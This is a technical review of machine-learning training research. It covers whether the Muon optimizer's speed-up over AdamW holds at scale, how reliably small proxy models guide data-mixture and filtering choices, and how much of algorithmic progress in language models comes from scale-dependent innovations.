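Optimizers offer a longer trail to follow, because one of them went from hobbyists' experiments to some of the largest models in the world. AdamW, the standard choice, handles each weight separately and scales its step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients (the signals that show how to lower the loss). Muon handles a layer's weights together, as a matrix. It keeps a running average M of recent gradients, which mathematicians can write as

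M = UΣVᵀ

Here U and V hold the directions in which M acts, and Σ holds its strength in each. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal, so weak directions get as large a step as strong ones. A short series of matrix multiplications approximates UVᵀ without calculating U and V. AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and other parameters that don't fit this scheme.

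Muon came out of a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time on eight chips fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), who introduced Muon, credit it with a 1.35-fold improvement in the record. Each new entry has to beat a recipe that many people have already tuned, which guards against weak baselines. But tricks that only suit small models can still win, and the same account warns that some of the later ones may not generalize to larger scales.

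Moonshot then tested Muon on models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters and reported that it was twice as fast as AdamW at every size. That claim led to a debate about how much of the gain was real.

### Why Muon's lead seemed to shrink

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared AdamW with ten other optimizers at 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, and with a few of the best at 1.2 billion. For each of these, the researchers worked out how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

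"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" reports that many earlier studies used a badly tuned AdamW. A popular recipe, copied from GPT-3, sets the learning rate at 0.0006. Choosing a better one made AdamW about twice as fast on a model of around 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that was twice as fast as AdamW with the old recipe might therefore have had no advantage over a well-tuned AdamW. Comparing optimizers at the same settings can also be unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion. Comparing them before training ends can mislead too, because the loss curves sometimes cross as the learning rate falls near the end.

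Muon and similar optimizers trained models at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, though their lead grew with the amount of data. At the largest size, Muon averaged 67.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 67.2 for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

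The comparison at 1.2 billion parameters is limited because the researchers predicted the best hyperparameters from searches on smaller models. On models of up to 520 million parameters, they changed one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped, but this would have taken too much compute at 1.2 billion. They did run a full search at that size for AdamW, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They did not report the same check for Muon.

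Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that wrong settings at the larger sizes had caused the decline. They worked out how maximal update parametrization applies to Muon and its relatives. If a hidden layer becomes four times as wide, Muon's learning rate should stay the same. AdamW's rule would divide it by four, making Muon's steps four times too small. Moonshot instead matched the typical size of Muon's updates to that of AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues consider this wrong too, because for a given learning rate it doubles the strength of an update when the layer becomes four times as wide.

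Under the paper's own rules for scaling settings, which also weaken weight decay in wider models, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The lead quickly vanished when the settings were not scaled properly.

Half a year later, part of the team behind *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found another way to recover the lost speed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), they start from the fact that a normalization layer usually cancels out the overall size of a weight matrix, so only its direction affects the loss. An update of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one: if the matrix is twice as large, it turns half as far. Weight decay keeps the size in check, but only indirectly and after a delay. Wen and colleagues' method, Hyperball, fixes the size instead:

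W ← R · normalize(W − ηR · normalize(u))

In this formula, W is the weight matrix, R is its fixed size, u is the update that Muon or AdamW computes, and η is the learning rate. "Normalize" here means dividing a matrix by its size. The learning rate now directly sets how far the matrix turns at each step.

At 1.2 billion parameters, plain Muon again gained only about 10% over AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30%, and more in longer runs. With Hyperball, the best learning rate changed by a factor of 1.4 across wide ranges of width and depth, compared with 2 to 4 for ordinary AdamW and Muon. In a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand, so tuning could explain some of this gap.

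| Study | Largest model in the speed-up tests | How settings were scaled up for Muon | Muon's speed relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, as reported by Qiu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Updates matched to AdamW's in size | 2 at every size |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 1.2 billion | Formula fitted to smaller searches | Up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Maximal update parametrization, weaker weight decay in wider models | Near 1.4 at every size |
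| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Fixed weight size (Hyperball) | 1.2 to 1.3, against 1.1 without Hyperball |

Tuning problems seem to have inflated some reported gains and reduced others. A poorly tuned AdamW made a gain of at most 1.4 look like 2, and unsuitable settings for the larger Muon models probably made a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 look like 1.1. The studies differ in their data, training length and architecture, so it is hard to tell from them whether a smaller decline remains after good tuning. The differences in loss are also tiny. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite, the difference between a gain of 1.4 and one of 1.1 amounts to about 1.2% of the loss.

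### Muon at a trillion parameters

Moonshot used a version of the Muon optimizer to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, before the argument over Muon was settled. To make this work, the company had to address an instability in attention.

Attention gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the current one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest score grows steadily during training until almost all the weight goes to very few tokens and the gradients spike. Training with Muon is prone to this. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the parameters that produce an attention head's scores whenever the largest score exceeds 100 (a head is one of the parallel units that compute attention). *The Hitchhiker's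 Guide to Agentic AI* reports that, with QK-Clip, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

Small experiments could easily have missed the explosion. *Muon Outperforms Adam* checked for it in its own models and ruled it out as a cause of Muon's advantage at the model size and with the normalization it used. A laboratory that had tested Muon only on such models would have judged the optimizer correctly but would not have been prepared for the explosion.

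Moonshot's fix doesn't carry over to every smaller model either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) used Muon to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before fine-tuning, 26 to 28 of the model's attention heads had scores above 100, and the largest score was about 4,800. Fine-tuning changed that maximum by no more than 1%, so there was almost no growth for Moonshot's threshold to prevent, and applying it would have interfered with heads that were working normally.

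K2 shows that Muon can train a model of this size, but not how much compute it saved, because there is no second K2 trained with AdamW for comparison. Later adoption is some evidence that Muon does save compute, since companies are unlikely to risk their most expensive runs on an optimizer they think is slower. According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek used Muon for GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and the chipmaker NVIDIA now provides software support for it. But these companies may also have based their judgement on small experiments.

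### Gains that depend on the measure

Most of these speed-ups are measured in tokens or training steps, not time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small language and image models. Muon did better in every comparison with equal data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language models, because Muon's calculations took up over half of the training time. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* cites work that used better software to bring this overhead below 10%, so Muon's slowness may be due more to the implementation than to the method.

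Muon was also more sensitive to tuning than AdamW. With one randomly chosen configuration, it fell an average of 13.7% short on the study's performance measure, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. If larger models are easier to tune, as Lourie and colleagues found at small scale, this disadvantage should shrink as models grow.

Fine-tuning may reverse the ranking. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, fine-tuned models that they had pretrained with either Muon or AdamW. The AdamW models did better once both had been pretrained on enough data, and larger models reached that point at fewer tokens per parameter.

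Li and colleagues explain this with the scores a model gives each candidate token before choosing one. They measure how far the correct token's score lies above the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. Fine-tuning disturbs all the scores, and with a larger ratio, the correct token's score can stay highest through a larger disturbance. Models pretrained with Muon had the larger ratio after little data, while those pretrained with AdamW had it after a lot. Li and colleagues also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that one step of ordinary gradient descent gains on Muon in this ratio as the data grows.

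This looks less like a tuning mistake than the shrinking speed-up does, because a better pretraining learning rate would not obviously change it. A team that compared only pretraining losses would miss it. It is unclear how this applies to K2, which was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter counting all its parameters, and many times more counting only the active ones.

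## Controlled pretraining experiments on training data

Training datasets are harder to compare fairly than optimizers or architectures, because a new dataset can change both which training settings work best and what a given loss means.

### How laboratories choose their data

A data recipe is the set of choices that turns raw text into a training set, such as which sources to mix and in what proportions, how strictly to filter out poor pages, and how many near-duplicates to remove. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at leading companies routinely train a small proxy model on each candidate recipe, with the same hyperparameters every time, and recommend the recipe whose proxy does best. A separate team then tunes the large model's hyperparameters for the chosen data.

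Researchers can't test every possible mixture of many data sources, so they train small proxy models on a sample of mixtures and use the results to estimate how the others would perform. *Olmix* (2026) uses groups of 64 or 128 proxies and tests proxies as small as 1 million parameters. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits a formula that predicts loss from the mixture, the model's size and the number of training tokens, and uses it to find good mixtures for much larger models.

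As with optimizers, a laboratory that only wants to pick a winner just needs the proxies to put the candidates in the right order.

### How often small and large models agree

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six of the sets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four came from automatic selection methods. On each of six test sets, they checked whether the training sets that gave a small model a low loss also did so for the largest model.

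The agreement was generally high with 57-million-parameter proxies, which used 175 times less compute than the largest model. It held even on some tasks where the small models answered no better than chance. Training on better data can make a model give the right answer slightly more probability, and this difference shows up in the loss even if the model still picks the wrong answer every time.

Results from models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute, no longer agreed with those from larger models on TriviaQA and SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, but they were still good predictors on the other four test sets.

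Khaddaj and colleagues also tested a more demanding use of proxies, selecting training data. They used a proxy to estimate how much each training example helped or hurt performance on a target task, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the examples that seemed most helpful. The large model's accuracy began to fall when the proxy was small enough to use only about a quarter of its compute. Still, examples chosen with any of the proxies, down to 125 million parameters, were much better than a random selection.

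Data teams often have to choose between two versions of the same web crawl, which are harder to tell apart than Wikipedia and a general crawl. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), came closer to that situation in *DataDecide* (2025). They trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes, many of which were variants of one another, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three random seeds for each combination of recipe and size, and 100 training tokens per parameter. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether results from the small models predicted which recipe would give the 1-billion-parameter model with the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

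The ranking at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each 150-million-parameter model used roughly 2% of the target model's compute. The ranking ordered about 60 pairs incorrectly, but some of those mistakes probably mattered little because the recipes were nearly tied. For some recipes, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks.

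The average combines benchmarks with very different results. Proxies trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute could rank recipes on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no proxy smaller than a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model did much better than chance.

Magnusson and colleagues also tested eight scaling-law methods, which involve training models at several sizes and extrapolating. None led to better decisions than a ranking at a single size for the same compute. Extrapolating should in principle help, because a ranking at one size can't be used to predict whether two trend lines will cross. The trend lines did cross often, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

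Recording the probability that a small model assigned to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, helped more. On two coding benchmarks, this change raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%.

### Rankings that flip with the learning rate

*DataDecide* set the learning rate and batch size by a formula based on model size, so every recipe got the same settings. Wang and colleagues argue that this apparently fair comparison answers the wrong question. The large model will get settings tuned to its data, so the best recipe is the one with the lowest loss after tuning:

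best recipe = the D for which min over λ of ℓ(D; λ) is lowest

ℓ(D; λ) is the loss on held-out text after training on dataset D with hyperparameters λ. A proxy experiment with fixed settings compares datasets at a single λ, which may suit one dataset better than another.

Wang and colleagues found that a small change in learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better. They compared DCLM, a well-known filtered web dataset, with a version of it that had stricter removal of repetitive text, training a 125-million-parameter model on each at two similar learning rates, both reasonable choices. DCLM gave better held-out loss and benchmark results at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the higher rate. The rankings were much less sensitive to the other main settings, such as batch size.

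One remedy is to tune every proxy separately, but the search that Lourie and colleagues recommend for architectures would then have to start again for each dataset. Wang and colleagues propose a much cheaper one, which is to train all the proxies with a very low learning rate. Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η. The held-out loss changes by approximately

Δℓ ≈ −η·g + (η²/2)·q

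g measures how well the direction that lowers the training loss matches the direction that lowers the held-out loss. q measures how sharply the held-out loss curves along the step, and so how much of the gain a large step loses by overshooting.

Suppose dataset A has g = 1 and q = 8, while dataset B has g = 0.9 and q = 2. At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.06 and B by 0.08, so B looks better. At η = 0.01, the ranking reverses, with A lowering the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0089. The curvature term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so at a low enough rate g alone determines the ranking.

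This explains why low learning rates give consistent rankings, but not why those rankings should hold for a large, well-tuned model. Wang and colleagues support that second claim mainly with two observations. A model's loss on a dataset at a tiny learning rate correlates strongly with the best loss it can reach on that dataset after tuning, and rankings at tiny learning rates hardly change with model size. They also prove a version of the claim for random-feature models, which are simple networks whose inner weights stay random while training adjusts only the output layer. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate low enough, it very probably ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would.

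They tested the method on 23 recipes: ten mixtures of sources, three existing web datasets, six levels of quality filtering and four of deduplication. The evaluation took more than 20,000 training runs because they tuned each large model to its own dataset. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxies and target was below 0.75 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). With rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for proxies from three model families. If the scores follow a bell curve, a proxy would pick the better of two recipes at most about 78% of the time at standard rates and at least about 88% of the time at the lower rates. At standard rates, a team that tested only its top few candidates at full scale could end up with a loss more than 0.25 worse than the best available.

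The recommended learning rates are 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so the proxies learn very little and their losses are useless as forecasts. According to Wang and colleagues, the proxies' ranking of datasets mostly reflects how similar each one is to the held-out text. The choice of that text is therefore crucial, and the method could miss a dataset that helps only after a model has learned a good deal. It rarely did so in these tests, but the largest target model had 1 billion parameters. The runs also never repeated text, and Wang and colleagues list repetition as an open problem.

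### Whether the best mixture changes with scale

Better proxy settings do not help if the best recipe for a small run really differs from the best one for a large run. *Domain2Vec* (2025) found little sign of such a difference. It mixed two collections, C4 and Knowledge Pile, in different proportions, and the mixtures ranked nearly the same for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The ranking depended heavily on the choice of held-out text.

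The results differ when good text is scarce. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed WikiText, about 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles, with ordinary web text. For several model sizes and training lengths, they looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText.

| Model size | Best WikiText share at 234 million tokens | At 935 million | At 3.74 billion |
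|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 124 million | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| 345 million | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| 1.17 billion | 100% | 30% | 15% |

A model trained only on WikiText makes two passes over it in the shortest run and would make 32 in the longest, with each additional pass helping less. Choosing the mix from a short experiment with the 1.17-billion-parameter model would therefore lead to 100% WikiText for a run that works best with 15%.

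Zhou and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the scarce dataset along with the run. If a share h of the target run's T tokens comes from a dataset of n tokens, the model reads that dataset T·h/n times. Cutting both T and n to a sixteenth leaves this number unchanged. The short experiment then recommended 5% WikiText, which is 10 percentage points from the best share, compared with 85 without the correction.

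The correction needs only a sixteenth of the target's tokens per run, but it failed with the 30-million-parameter model. That model does best with about 24 readings of WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of WikiText has too little variety to teach it much. With three sources instead of two, a single short experiment was not enough. Zhou and colleagues also shortened the run without shrinking the model, and the best share depends on model size. For the same 3.74 billion tokens, it fell from 75% to 15% as the model grew (last column of the table). The larger models needed only about five readings. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) likewise found that larger models get more out of limited data, and it fits a formula that sets the mixture from the amount of scarce text and the compute budget.

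Filtering raises a similar problem, since a stricter filter leaves less text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 3%, the top 10%, the top 30% or all of them. The 3% filter did best at 10²⁰ operations, roughly what a 1-billion-parameter model needs under the Chinchilla rule, and the 30% filter did best at 10²³. No run repeated any text, so scarcity can't fully explain the shift. It fits the earlier account of rare tasks, in which a small network has room only for what appears most often in its training data and so gains more from concentrated data.

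*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with plenty of compute and limited data, sufficiently large and well-trained models did best with no filter, although unfiltered text hurt performance at low compute. In that setting, a laboratory that chose its filter by testing small proxy models would make its large model worse.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied the strictness of a different kind of filter across model sizes and training lengths, and found no clear pattern after accounting for noise. It suggests that the trend towards looser filters in the benchmark-matching study came partly from extrapolation. It is plausible that filters should be looser at larger scale, but these experiments don't establish how far to loosen a filter chosen at small scale.

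### From loss to task performance

Even when developers forecast the loss correctly, they may still be unable to predict how well a model will perform the tasks they want it to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. It called a task predictable if its score followed a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, the 39% mentioned earlier, met this standard. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

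The figure depends on how researchers run the tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho could compare the results for ten of the tasks with those from *DataDecide*. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in *DataDecide* but rose and fell in the earlier study, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Scores on BoolQ showed no trend in *DataDecide*, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better measurement might therefore make more tasks predictable.

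Researchers who compare models trained on different datasets need a common held-out text, and their choice of text can change which dataset looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered conversational questions at a given held-out loss. RedPajama looked better when the held-out text came from C4, but the ranking reversed when the text was computer code.

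Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines the relation between loss and ability. They used more than 6,000 saved models, including intermediate stages of training, and measured ability by the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For any one training dataset, the results lay close to a curve of the form

task loss = K · (held-out loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

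where E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, its optimizer settings or the length of text it reads at once moved models along this curve but hardly shifted the curve itself. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that works quite differently, made little difference. Changing the training data produced a new curve.

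Their results for models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, show the contrast. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the Pile combines many kinds of sources.

| Training data | Architecture | Average held-out loss | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Llama (transformer) | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama (transformer) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
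| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | Llama (transformer) | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu have the same held-out loss, but their task losses differ by 0.74. When trained on the same data, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16. The Pile gives the lowest held-out loss, partly because the held-out texts include some of the Pile. A team that chose its data by held-out loss would therefore pick the Pile and get a worse model for these tasks than it would with FineWeb-Edu.

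### Why architecture results are easier to carry upward

Suppose a new architecture needs 20% less compute to reach any given loss on the same data. Models trained on the same data have roughly equal ability at equal loss, so the new architecture also needs 20% less compute to reach any given ability. This includes abilities that no small model has yet, so the researcher doesn't have to forecast them. Lourie and colleagues base their whole method for small experiments on this argument. The argument can fail, as it did for the sigmoid attention described earlier.

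A new dataset may change the relationship between loss and task performance, so researchers can't rely on lower loss and have to predict task performance directly. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that most tasks in their survey did not scale predictably. They conclude that small experiments have limited power to predict large-scale results when the data changes, and they restrict their advice to research on models.

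Small models are more dependable for choosing between data recipes, which is simpler than forecasting scores. *DataDecide* used them to pick the better recipe in about four pairs out of five. But its largest runs used 100 billion tokens, while Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion, and a good source that is large enough for the shorter run may have to be repeated many times in the longer one. The small models were also poor guides to some skills. On two mathematics benchmarks, they predicted which data would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model hardly better than chance, whichever measure Magnusson and colleagues used to score them. The predictions became reliable only when the researchers also scored the large models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, and a higher probability does not guarantee that a model solves more problems.

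## The historical record of algorithmic progress

Developers have carried methods from small language models to larger ones for more than a decade. To study the methods still in use, researchers take a modern training recipe, swap one component for its older equivalent, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Repeating this at several compute levels shows whether the newer component's benefit changes with scale. These experiments only cover innovations that developers adopted, so they leave out ideas that looked good on a small model and then failed on a large one.

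### A 22,000-fold gain to explain

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the overall gain by fitting a scaling law, with a term for progress over time, to published results from hundreds of models. They found that better algorithms alone halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every 8.4 months. Ten years at that rate gives a roughly 22,000-fold gain, which Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for over 2012 to 2023.

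The estimate's 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over ten years means a gain of anywhere from about 100 million-fold down to about 340-fold. The method is also biased, because the newest algorithms tended to appear in the models with the most compute. If an innovation helps more at large scale, some of the effect of compute can be wrongly attributed to time. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill which found that correcting for this might make the estimated progress ten times smaller.

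### Swapping the old parts back in

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They reverted one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Older component | Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm (with RMSNorm) | Pre-norm (with RMSNorm) | 1.87 |
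| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Layer normalization | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09 |
| Earlier learning rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05 |

(A position encoding tells the model where each token stands in the text. An activation function is the simple non-linear step that each unit applies to its input.)

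These gains are mostly smaller than those in the papers that introduced the methods, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in the wider literature. Some of the gains depend heavily on the baseline. SGD, the plain optimizer that Adam and AdamW replaced, performed very badly with batch sizes above 128. With a batch size of 64 and high momentum, it came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW, so a comparison with a poorly tuned SGD would have shown a much larger gain for AdamW. The rotary encoding may help more on long texts than on the 128-token passages in these experiments.

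The gains from separate components also did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they replaced the whole transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so this test would overrate the modern engine.

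The size of this effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues find a gain of 1.33 when they fit curves to runs at several sizes. When they measure the gain directly from individual training runs, it is 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

Either way, the measured changes account for a gain of less than 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from the literature for innovations that are hard to test at this size. They put the gain from mixture of experts at about 2-fold and noted that a poor tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) can raise training costs by 68%. They did not test datasets, but most common web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of 3 of each other. The combined total was under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

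### The transformer's growing advantage

Those measurements came from a very small model, so the missing progress might appear only at larger scale. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. They searched for the best learning rate at 11 widths, fitted a trend to the results, and used it to set the learning rate for each run.

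The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the tested range. Loss above an irreducible 1.9 fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. By the gain formula given earlier, a millionfold rise in compute would multiply the transformer's advantage by about 48.

The retro transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, close enough to the modern transformer's that Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements since 2017 as giving the same gain at every scale. If that small difference is real, the improvements' combined gain would still grow by a factor of 1.8 over a millionfold rise in compute. Models trained with SGD and AdamW also scaled at almost the same rate.

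The transformer was better even at the smallest size. A team choosing between the two architectures from these small runs would have chosen correctly, but would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger sizes.

### How small runs produced a bad rule for large ones

The other innovation whose value depended strongly on scale was Chinchilla's correction of the 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues, described earlier, which developers had followed until then. At 10²² operations, the 2020 rule prescribes about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter gives about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. With the fitted constants used earlier, the predicted loss is 2.23 for the first model and 2.15 for the second.

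Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error to three features of the original experiments: small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings, and the same warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) for every run.

Embeddings take up much of a small model. In the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained, they account for 12.9 million (50,257 × 256) of the 29 million parameters. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, they are a tiny fraction. Leaving them out of the parameter count makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. The fixed warm-up also distorted the results for small models, because it took up too much of the shortest training runs.

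The old rule wasted more compute as training runs grew beyond the scale where it happened to be nearly right. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a developer following it at 2 × 10²³ operations needed more than nine times as much compute as one using the best split. This is a clear historical case of developers drawing the wrong conclusion about large training runs from small experiments, but the underlying relation did not change with size. Better measurements on small models could have caught at least part of the error, and the later disputes over Muon suggest the same about tuning.

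### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues then combined the gains and extrapolated them to the compute of leading models in each year. In their revised paper, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, down from 6,930-fold in the November 2025 version. The two scale-dependent changes, from LSTM to transformer and from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, contribute a factor of about 1,270. That is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.7, which is 1.33 for the newer transformer components multiplied by 2 for mixture of experts.

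The reconstructed gain of 3,360-fold over ten years is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations may account for the difference. The difference may also not need explaining, since the smaller figure is well within Ho and colleagues' interval.

If the reconstruction is roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from a few that became more valuable as compute grew. For example, suppose each model in a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new inventions, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

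People who train small models have therefore gained much less from the same innovations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares the gains using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. The efficiency of leading models rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, mostly because of the transformer.

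Forethought also argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale by giving mixture of experts a fixed gain of 2. It cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² operations and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰. Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, yet the larger estimate is for the smaller scale, so they disagree considerably. Gundlach and colleagues leave open how the gain from mixture of experts scales.

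### A conclusion about large models from 29 million parameters

The main weakness of the reconstruction is that it draws its conclusion about large models from small ones. Its largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual formula, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 2 × 10²³, a million times further. They argue that small experiments understate some innovations, but their argument relies on small experiments to show how those innovations scale.

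Irreducible loss values between 1.6 and 2.2 gave similar totals, but the 25% changes to the exponents described earlier affected the total far more. The two scale-dependent innovations still made up most of the progress in those tests, so the claim about which innovations mattered most is more robust than the estimate of total progress.

The LSTM's exponent is the less certain of the two, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings at every size might also improve how LSTMs scale.

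Published results from 2017 offer a rough check at somewhat larger scale. *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the compute behind the first transformers with that of the best rival translation systems and estimated a 10- to 50-fold gain. Those transformers used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Ho and colleagues' analysis put the transformer's gain at about 60-fold. According to Forethought, Gundlach and colleagues' curves give about 91-fold at the compute of the original transformer. These estimates come from different tasks, and one of the rivals was a convolutional network rather than an LSTM, but most are well above the 7.9-fold gain measured on the smallest models. They make it more believable that the advantage kept growing for a while beyond 29 million parameters, though they can't show that it kept growing over another ten-thousandfold rise in compute.

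### Sorting innovations by their need for compute

Foley and colleagues, in a paper later titled *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided innovations into two categories. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones give large gains at high compute but little or no gain, or harm, at low compute. They classified seven innovations, mainly by reading the papers describing them.

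| Innovation | Estimated gain | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.84 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1 in training, 12.1 in generating text | Dependent |
| FlashAttention | 2–4 | Independent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalization | 1.67 | Independent |

The largest gains are all in the dependent category, which fits the reconstruction above. But most of these estimates come from a single comparison at one scale, so they cannot show how a gain changes with scale. The upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which also differ in many other ways.

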